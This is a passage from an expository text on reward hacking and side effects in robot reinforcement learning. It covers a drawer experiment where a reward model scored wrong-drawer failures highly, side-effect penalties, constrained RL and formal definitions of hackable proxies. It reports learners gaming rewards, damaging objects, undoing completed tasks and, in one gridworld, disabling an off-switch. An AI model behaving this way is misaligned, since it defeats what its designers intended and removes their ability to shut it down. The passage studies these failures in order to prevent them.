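Training with Robometer as the reward increased wrong-drawer failures about as much as successes, while training with the true signal increased successes and barely changed wrong-drawer failures. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards was 9.2 points (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). These failures increased in all five policies trained on Robometer, and in three more in a repeat of the experiment.

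The third reward in the table is the most informative about ordinary practice, because it follows the method that Robometer's developers recommend. It penalizes the robot for each step until the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures exceeded that threshold.

Luo's team then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. The three Robometer policies and three completion policies made 40 attempts each, and the original policy made 120. Wrong-drawer failures were 8.3% of attempts with the original policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal.

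Like other exploits of a scoring rule, this one could carry over from simulation to hardware, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0 and comes from one cabinet and six trained policies. The robot also learned only in simulation, so the experiment shows that a physical robot can carry out a hack learned there, but not that it would find one by trial and error on hardware.

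### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer who had trained on Robometer would probably have been satisfied. Success had gone up, and the reward model had looked accurate beforehand.

A common measure of that accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failures score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect model would get 1 and random guessing 0.5.

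On the original policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of .850. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, it was .539, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. There were 72 of these and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914, but its AUROC for wrong-drawer failures was 0.539. The weighted average was 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. It was this high because most of the failures were roughly of the kind where the robot never moves a drawer, which is easy to mark down.

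To find out what Robometer had missed, the researchers scored the same videos again with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored below 0.02 on average. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that opened the upper drawer only 0.60. Robometer matched the videos to the general task of opening a drawer, but not to the specific drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward made the same mistake, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the upper one.

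This casts doubt on RoboReward's good results with paraphrases. A model that is largely insensitive to the details of an instruction will give steady scores whether the wording or the meaning changes. Robometer's relatively good response to wrong placements in RRM-Bench-1K did not prevent the problem here either, since an average over 52 tasks is a poor guide to how a model will score one cabinet task.

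### Which failures become more common

The wrong-drawer failures could spread as long as they scored higher than the attempts they replaced, even if they scored no higher than successes. Luo and colleagues show this with a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. A similar penalty kept the Minecraft learner close to human play.

Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces a rollout $\tau$, $p(\tau)$ the probability after training, and $r(\tau)$ the score. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

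$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau p(\tau) \log \frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises it.

Now take two rollouts, A and B, and move a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from B to A. The average score changes by $\varepsilon\,(r(A) - r(B))$. The penalty changes by

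$$\varepsilon\,\beta \left[\log \frac{p(A)}{p_0(A)} - \log \frac{p(B)}{p_0(B)}\right]$$

At the optimum these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise a further shift in one direction or the other would bring an improvement. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

The same holds for every pair of rollouts, so each new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by an exponential of the score:

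$$p(\tau) \;\propto\; p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

An invented example, with proportions close to the drawer experiment's, illustrates the effect. Out of 100 attempts, 17 are successes that score 0.80, 14 are wrong-drawer failures that score 0.75, and 69 are other failures that score 0.20. The value of $\beta$ is 0.3.

| Outcome | Attempts before | Score | Multiplier $e^{r/0.3}$ | Product | Share after |
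|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 245 | 45% |
| Wrong drawer | 14 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 171 | 31% |
| Other failure | 69 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 134 | 24% |

Success has risen from 17% to 45%, and wrong-drawer failures have more than doubled, even though the reward model ranks every success above every wrong-drawer failure. Both outcomes gained share from the 69 attempts that achieved little.

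When the penalty is heavy and the policy moves only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average over all rollouts. In the example, that average is 0.38, so the outcome scoring 0.75 becomes more common. In the real experiment, Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.64 for successes, both above the average of 0.32 over all attempts.

The danger therefore depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. Suppose a better policy starts with 80 successes, 14 wrong-drawer failures and 6 other failures, with the same three scores. The average score is now 0.757, so wrong-drawer failures score slightly below average and should become a little rarer.

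Harder optimisation can also raise the success rate at first and then lower it. If we swap the two top scores in the first example, wrong-drawer failures get 0.80 and successes get 0.75. With $\beta$ at 0.3, success still rises, to 38%. With $\beta$ at 0.02, optimisation favours the highest-scoring outcome so strongly that 91% of results are wrong-drawer failures and 9% are successes.

Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in simulated runs where training could only choose which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise the policy turned into movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

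The formula only reweights rollouts that the initial policy already produces, whereas real training also creates new behaviour. Its predictions were still fairly close for the main drawer experiment. After the researchers chose $\beta$ to match the observed rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The actual increases, averaged over all eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The predictions were less accurate for other rewards, and in one case the formula predicted a 33-point gain in success when the policies gained 16.

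### Predicting a failure before training

A rule is more convincing if it predicts new results than if it only explains past ones, so the researchers used theirs to make predictions about a second simulated task. In this task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby.

The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and colour had little effect. It could therefore stack the decoy instead of the target, so the relevant comparison was between Robometer's scores for those two outcomes. Robometer scored a stack higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy.

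The team considered three arrangements. In the first, the target was in the first position and a decoy of nearly the same red was in the second. Decoy stacks averaged .67 and target stacks .55, so the rule predicted that training would favour the decoy. In the second, the team swapped the cubes. Decoy stacks averaged .52 and target stacks .73, so the rule predicted no increase. In the third, the team returned the target to the first position but trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer easily distinguished blue from red, and its preference across both decoys combined was for the target's position.

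All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero, and success rates reached 88% and 84%. When the reward was the simulator's record of a correct stack, wrong stacks also disappeared in the first arrangement, so the task itself did not cause the increase.

These predictions are the best evidence for the rule, but they also show that using it takes judgement, because the engineer has to know which outcomes the policy trades off against each other. In the second arrangement, the average over all attempts was .34. Someone who compared the decoy's .52 with that average, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase.

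Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check to run before training. An engineer runs the initial policy 120 to 512 times, labels the attempts, scores them with the reward model, and rejects the reward if wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with. One training run uses 5,040 attempts, so the check is small enough for a person to label the attempts on a physical robot. It was correct in all nine studies where they tried it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. When the researchers scored their hardware videos, wrong-drawer failures averaged .59, against .10 for all attempts, which would have been a clear warning.

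But the check compares only categories that someone has already defined, so an exploit that nobody expected would be mixed in with the other failures. It can also miss behaviour that the initial policy never shows but learns later.

### Putting the other objects back

The reward model gave high scores to wrong-drawer failures because the images showed a drawer moving. To correct this, the researchers remove that movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, they return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the eight frames again, and give the new frames to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show no drawer opened.

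The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while successes still averaged .61. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, nearly the same changes as with the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, three new policies ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, 13.3 points less than the Robometer policies, although the interval again ran from about 3 to 23 points.

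Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the repair works because of the reset. A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, also failed. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer by at least that much, so the rule withheld reward from nearly every success. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

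Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks every object's position and can reset it. A robot learning in a real kitchen produces only camera images, and nobody can film the same attempt again with the upper drawer untouched. The method also assumes that anything the instruction doesn't mention is irrelevant to the score. If the arm knocks over a cup on its way to the drawer, the re-rendered frames show the cup upright, so the reward model doesn't penalize the robot.

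## Why does a high-scoring robot disturb or damage its surroundings?

The knocked-over cup and the broken vase are side effects. The robot opened the right drawer or delivered its box, so it earned its reward without anyone misjudging the result, unlike when it opened the wrong drawer. Knocking over the cup or breaking the vase doesn't lower the return, so training will favor doing so for any gain in reward, however small.

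Take a robot that loses 1 point per step until it delivers its box. The straight path takes 5 steps and breaks a vase, and the detour takes 7. Ignoring discounting, the returns are −5 and −7, so the robot breaks the vase to save two steps. If the designer adds a penalty $p$ for breaking it, the detour wins only when

$$-7 > -5 - p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 2$$

If a robot loses 1 point per step, and the direct route takes 5 steps while the detour that avoids damage takes 7, a damage penalty of 1 would not change its route. If someone moved a sofa and the detour grew to 12 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 7. Rewarding delivery instead of penalising time still favours the shorter route, because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 1.9 points more at step 5 than at step 7.

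To write a reward function that penalizes all such damage, the designer must think of everything the robot might hit, such as a vase. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with commercial contracts, which economists expect to have gaps because a complete contract is impossible or too costly to write. It argues that a perfect reward specification is usually unattainable too, and that researchers should plan for the gaps instead of treating each one as a design error.

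### When the reward covers only part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm such a gap can do in a simplified world. The state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, such as how tidy a room is or how many vases are intact. People's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. The robot's reward depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$.

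Their first theorem states that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the reward, so the state would not have been final.

One of their examples has four attributes, with utility equal to their sum and a limit of 100 on the sum of their squares. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the reward counts only the first two. If those two start at 3 and the others at 6.4, utility is 18.8. As the robot shifts resources to the first two, all four attributes reach 5, where utility peaks at 20. The reward is still rising, so the robot continues until the first two are at 7.07 and the others at 0. By then the reward has risen from 6 to 14.1, and utility has fallen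 to 14.1.

The second theorem concerns unlimited losses. It says that utility will end up below any level you care to name, provided that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor and that the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also assumes that the robot pushes its reward as high as it can go.

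A robot in a room meets some of these assumptions. Its reward is almost certainly incomplete. The trade-off between rewarded and missing attributes holds for a vase on the shortest path, since avoiding it adds two steps, but not for a vase in a cupboard, since breaking that one gains nothing. A delivery also ends, and once the robot has found the five-step route, further damage earns it no more reward. The loss from a broken vase is limited to what the vase was worth, although the limit would be far higher for a fire or an injured person. The theorems are a good reason to expect damage wherever damage helps the score, but they do not imply that an ordinary household robot will eventually wreck the room.

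Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In one, people keep revising the reward as they watch the results, which works in the model if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the other, the robot leaves unchanged every attribute the reward omits, so any gain in a suitably chosen reward is also a gain in utility. This second remedy is difficult to apply because the list of things to preserve is long and nobody has written it down.

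### Damage during training and damage afterwards

A robot may also break a vase because it has not yet learned what its actions do. A correct reward does not prevent this, since the penalty arrives after the vase has broken. If a robot breaks a vase in 2% of its attempts and needs 1,000 attempts to learn to avoid them, it will break about 20 vases, even if the finished policy never touches one. A robot that learns in simulation with a reward that omits vases breaks nothing real during training, but it may then break a real vase on every delivery.

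Exploration on hardware can damage the robot as well as its surroundings. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a physical walking robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes large-scale random exploration on physical robots as generally impractical, partly because of such wear. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports collisions, although a program-writing agent controlled its robots rather than a conventional reinforcement learner. One robot swung its base into a cabinet while turning, and another drove its elbow into a camera. After each collision, the agent wrote a rule for its later programs, such as checking the whole area that the base would sweep.

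Engineers can limit this kind of damage without changing the task reward. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a low-cost robot with a reflex that responds to high electrical current, which keeps a learner's random actions from damaging the robot. Experiments on it can run for weeks without human intervention. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery controller to reduce falls during training, though so far only in simulation.

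Safe exploration methods do not correct the reward, so a learner can explore without an accident and still settle on a policy that breaks a vase. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes the same point and proposes a penalty for the finished policy's effects that does not require a list of fragile objects.

### Penalising lost possibilities

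An earlier penalty of this type came from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They wanted a robot to spare a vase that it could walk round, but still to break eggs when someone asked for an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. They instead subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

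Here $s'$ is a baseline state to compare with the actual one, $d$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving two steps should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

To define $d$, they first define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

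$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is simply the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the actual state $s$ with the baseline $s'$. Its penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ possible states $y$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s'; y) - R(s; y)\bigr)$$

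Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with one vase, which is either intact or broken, giving 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all of them. Once the vase breaks, it can never again reach the ten states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. If the penalty applies once, any $\beta$ above 4 makes the detour worthwhile, without anyone having to specify that the vase matters.

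A simpler measure would depend only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 after any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase in a room of 100 has no reason to spare the other 99. Relative reachability penalizes each further breakage, but the penalties shrink quickly. The first breakage adds a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001, because each one halves the number of states still within reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, which could correct this.

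Turner and colleagues replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, the learner estimates $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the return it could get by that standard if it took action $a$ now and then did its best. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these estimates compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

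$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

A robot might estimate three auxiliary rewards at 5, 3 and 2 if it does nothing, and at 5, 1 and 1 if it breaks the vase. The estimates change by a total of 3, which is divided by the do-nothing total of 10. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default value Turner's team used, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by about 0.2.

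Random goals work because an action that closes off many possibilities tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers forgot to write down. In a test where the learner could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out, five random rewards were enough to prevent this.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can produce new misbehaviour. A robot penalised for every departure from the room's starting state, the obvious baseline, will try to stop other people from changing the room. Krakovna's team showed this in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which the learner moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the learner took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

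Penalizing differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing all along removes this incentive but creates an incentive to undo the task. In a second gridworld, the learner earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it fell. If the learner had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a deviation and kept incurring a penalty. To avoid the penalty, the learner put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

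Turner and colleagues proposed a baseline that avoids both problems, and Krakovna's group adopted a variant of it. At each step, this baseline compares the action with doing nothing for that step only. The learner is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it receives the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on a belt that will carry it to the edge, the method also predicts what would happen if the robot then stayed idle.

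The table gives results for the discounted form of relative reachability, with 20 repetitions of each experiment. A score of 1 means the learner did the task as the designers wanted, and 0 means it did what they wanted to avoid. In the third gridworld, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, and it can't be retrieved.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
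| Starting state | 0 | High | Near 1 |
| Doing nothing throughout | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Doing nothing for one step | Near 1 | High | Near 1 |

The wrong baseline did worse than no penalty in two of the three worlds. The good results also depended partly on tuning $\beta$. For every world, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on their own measure of safe performance, which was hidden from the learner. A designer who has not thought of the vase would have no such measure for choosing $\beta$.

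Turner's team ran five gridworlds, which also tested whether the learner would bump into a person, block a moving pallet or disable its off-switch. Attainable utility preservation achieved the best possible outcome in all five, compared with three for relative reachability and two for a learner with no penalty. However, relative reachability used the older baseline of doing nothing throughout, and the team expects that it would also have passed all five with their design choices. The version of attainable utility preservation that passed all five planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

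Their penalty counts gains as well as losses because of the off-switch. A robot that avoids being switched off keeps more of its options, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to accept shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want. Too heavy a penalty stops the robot from doing its task. In Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every auxiliary opportunity, so the final step earned $1 - \lambda$. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative and the learner never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ from experience to limit how often bad outcomes occur, but it does so outside robotics.

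"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a machine in motion. Krakovna's group give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills anyway, so spilling the coffee adds no penalty. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then someone has to define a sensible default for each task. A walking robot has the same problem, because cutting power to its legs makes it fall over.

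Relative reachability is also hard to scale, because its exact form compares every pair of states, and ten objects with 100 possible positions each can be arranged in $10^{20}$ ways. Attainable utility preservation needs only one set of estimates per auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a set of large, changing worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. A single random auxiliary reward prevented many side effects, with a modest loss of task performance. These worlds are still grids, and no one appears to have published a test of either penalty on a physical robot.

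People can instead tell a robot which side effects they mind. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot asks for approval, corrections or demonstrations in the situations where its predictions about side effects have been least reliable. It can learn, for example, that breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet, a difference that reachability alone would not capture. The method assumes that the answers are accurate, and a person still has to notice the damage.

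### Limits on force, speed and contact

Robot engineers more often state what the robot must not do and train it within those limits. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner has a cost function alongside its reward. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, it looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ whose expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ stays within a limit $d$. A common way to do this is to solve

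$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \bigl[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\bigr]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$, which tends to rise while the policy is over the limit and fall while it is under. In the delivery example, let the cost be 1 for a broken vase and the limit 0.1 per delivery. While $\lambda$ is below 2, the robot goes straight through the vase and exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 2, the robot takes the detour and $\lambda$ falls. The multiplier therefore settles near 2, the value the designer previously had to work out by hand. If someone moves the sofa and training continues, $\lambda$ will rise to 7.

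In this example, the constraint limits only the average cost, so the robot may still break one vase in ten. The robot can also exceed the limit during training. The constraint covers vases only because someone included them in the cost function.

A limit on contact force doesn't require a list of objects to protect, but it protects some objects better than others. A force of about 2 newtons, applied 25 cm above the table, tips over a 1 kg vase with a base 10 cm wide. A limit low enough to protect the vase would leave the robot too weak to open a stiff drawer.

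Recent results suggest that such limits can work but are hard to train with. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) trained a policy to insert parts and gave it the force limit as an input. A version without this input could finish the task but did not adapt enough to meet the tightest limit. *ContactRL* (2025) reports success in 87% of 1,000 attempts at a simulated task that involved touching a person's hand, compared with 33% and 56% for two standard constrained methods.

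Collisions are especially hard to train against because the cost signal arrives only when the robot hits something. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) notes that favouring a low total cost can also favour a policy that hardly moves. Tetteh and Fleming added signals from an image-and-text model to training in a driving simulator, and the rate of catastrophes in the hardest setting fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. They found no evidence that the signals anticipated collisions, so it is unclear why the simulated driving became safer.

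*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses another method to keep the robot within hardware limits. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the method cuts off future reward with some probability. If the robot would earn 50 points in the rest of the attempt and the probability is 10%, a violation reduces its expected reward by 5 points. The method requires future rewards to be positive. The delivery robot loses a point per step, so it would benefit if breaking the vase cut off those future losses.

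A separate guard can also block dangerous actions after training. Pham and Luong (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested one on five navigation policies that follow written directions. Standard tests let a policy slide along whatever it hits, so collisions barely hinder it. When collisions stopped forward motion, the guard cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised success by 7 to 29 percentage points. *VLSA* (2025) likewise found that a guarded arm succeeded more often in clutter, partly because an unguarded arm could knock over objects, which then hid the ones it needed.

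In those tests, safety and success went together because collisions interfered with the task, so an ordinary reward already discourages them to some extent. The vase is harder to protect because breaking it makes the delivery faster, and a guard will prevent that only if its rules cover the vase. Wan and colleagues add that even a formal safety guarantee holds only if its criteria, perception of the scene and physics model accurately represent the task.

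### Measuring damage directly

Most simulators do not record damage, so a policy can look successful while it dents the furniture. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added this information to two household simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses some through excessive force, heat, cold or liquid. For mechanical damage, the loss at each moment is

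$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0)$$

$F_\parallel$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock, and $F_\perp$ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each force counts. $E$ is the load the object can bear unharmed, which is lower for a glass than for a saucepan, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast the object loses health above that load.

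The team then trained policies by reinforcement learning, subtracting the total damage from the task reward. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate did so safely, with every object's health above 95, in over 80% of attempts. With the task reward alone, the figure was almost 0%. Further training with the penalty raised safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects.

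This penalty is less general than relative reachability, since someone must set the parameters for each kind of object. But the designer doesn't have to anticipate how a particular task might damage those objects. The penalty would not apply to an intact vase that ends up out of reach on top of a wardrobe, whereas relative reachability would count the loss of access.

Balaji and colleagues also used the health scores to test GR00T, a general robot policy from NVIDIA that learned mainly from demonstrations. In simulation, it opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but in only 4% without damage. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but safely in only 8%. GR00T was not maximising a reward in these tests, so reward hacking does not explain the damage. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would still have missed the damage.

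Their hardware test also used imitation. They trained policies in simulation on people's demonstrations, and for one version they discarded every demonstration in which an object lost more than 5 points of health. They then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 20 attempts each at shelving a cereal box or pouring water near a laptop. Training only on the careful demonstrations cut unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on the laptop, from 75% of attempts to 15%. Task completion was 75%, compared with 70% without the filtering. Because a real bottle has no health score, the researchers judged safety by watching for visible harm. A robot that learned on hardware with a damage penalty would need its own way to measure that harm.

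## When is it safe to optimise a proxy reward?

Most of the repairs described so far came after someone saw a learner misbehave. Designers would rather know before training whether a reward is safe, and several mathematical results address this question. They compare each policy's proxy return, which training raises, with its true return, which measures the intended outcome. Designers can seldom write down the true reward (if they could, they would train on it), but they can still work out how closely the two returns must agree for training to be safe.

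### Rewards that never contradict each other

The definition of a hackable proxy mentioned earlier comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It requires two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that changing from the first to the second raises the proxy return $\tilde J$ and lowers the true return $J$:

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

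If there are no such policies, the two rewards are unhackable.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true return is the number of rooms cleaned. The proxy rewards only a clean attic.

| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
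| All three | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 point each for the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, at least for a robot that follows a fixed list of rooms. This proxy ignores only the kitchen, which is worth 1 point, and any rise in the proxy return adds at least 1 point from the other two rooms, so the true return can't fall.

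A proxy with only roughly correct weights can also be unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Learners usually choose their actions partly at random, so suppose the robot cleans each room with a certain probability. If all three probabilities are 0.5, the average return is 1 under the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. If the attic's probability then rises to 0.6 and the kitchen's falls to 0.3, the proxy return rises to 1.1 but the true return falls to 1.4, so the proxy is hackable after all.

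Skalse's team prove that the same thing happens in any environment with a finite number of states and actions. A policy's return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Here $F^\pi(s,a)$, the visit count, is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward is a direction in that space along which the return rises. Unless two rewards point the same way, moving in some direction raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In the example, this means raising the attic's visit count a little and lowering the kitchen's. From any point with room to move in every direction, a small step this way reaches another policy, and these two policies are the pair that the definition requires.

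The only exceptions are trivial pairs, in which one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, and equivalent pairs, in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because it applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. Examples include the set of all policies within 1% of the best proxy return and the set of policies that pick one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

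The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies, which has no room for small steps. Skalse's team show that for almost any finite set and any true reward, some other reward ranks the policies differently but never contradicts the true one. It can be found by gradually turning the true reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is the one required. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original proof. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, because if they did, the first tie would be between all the policies.

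The attic-and-bedroom proxy could be unhackable because the eight possible lists of rooms form a finite set. Training normally changes a neural network policy's probabilities gradually, so the policy doesn't stay within a finite set like this.

### Possible hacks and actual ones

A hackable proxy may never cause any trouble. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The definition even covers behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change would get a low proxy return, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy. The proof makes no assumption about exploration, which largely determines whether a learner finds an exploit.

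The definition also doesn't account for the size of the disagreement. Under it, a proxy that wrongly ranks two policies a hundredth of a point apart is as hackable as one that leads a robot to wreck a room. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing attributes addresses the size of the loss, but only under assumptions about limited resources that Skalse's result doesn't require.

An unhackable proxy is not necessarily useful. A reward that is always zero is unhackable whatever the true reward, because it gives every policy the same return, but for the same reason a robot learns nothing from it. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is better, but a robot with a fixed list can earn the full proxy return without ever cleaning the kitchen.

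Proving that a realistic proxy is unhackable is therefore not a practical way to ensure safety. Skalse et al. conclude that designers who optimise a reward have to restrict the available policies or control the optimisation.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

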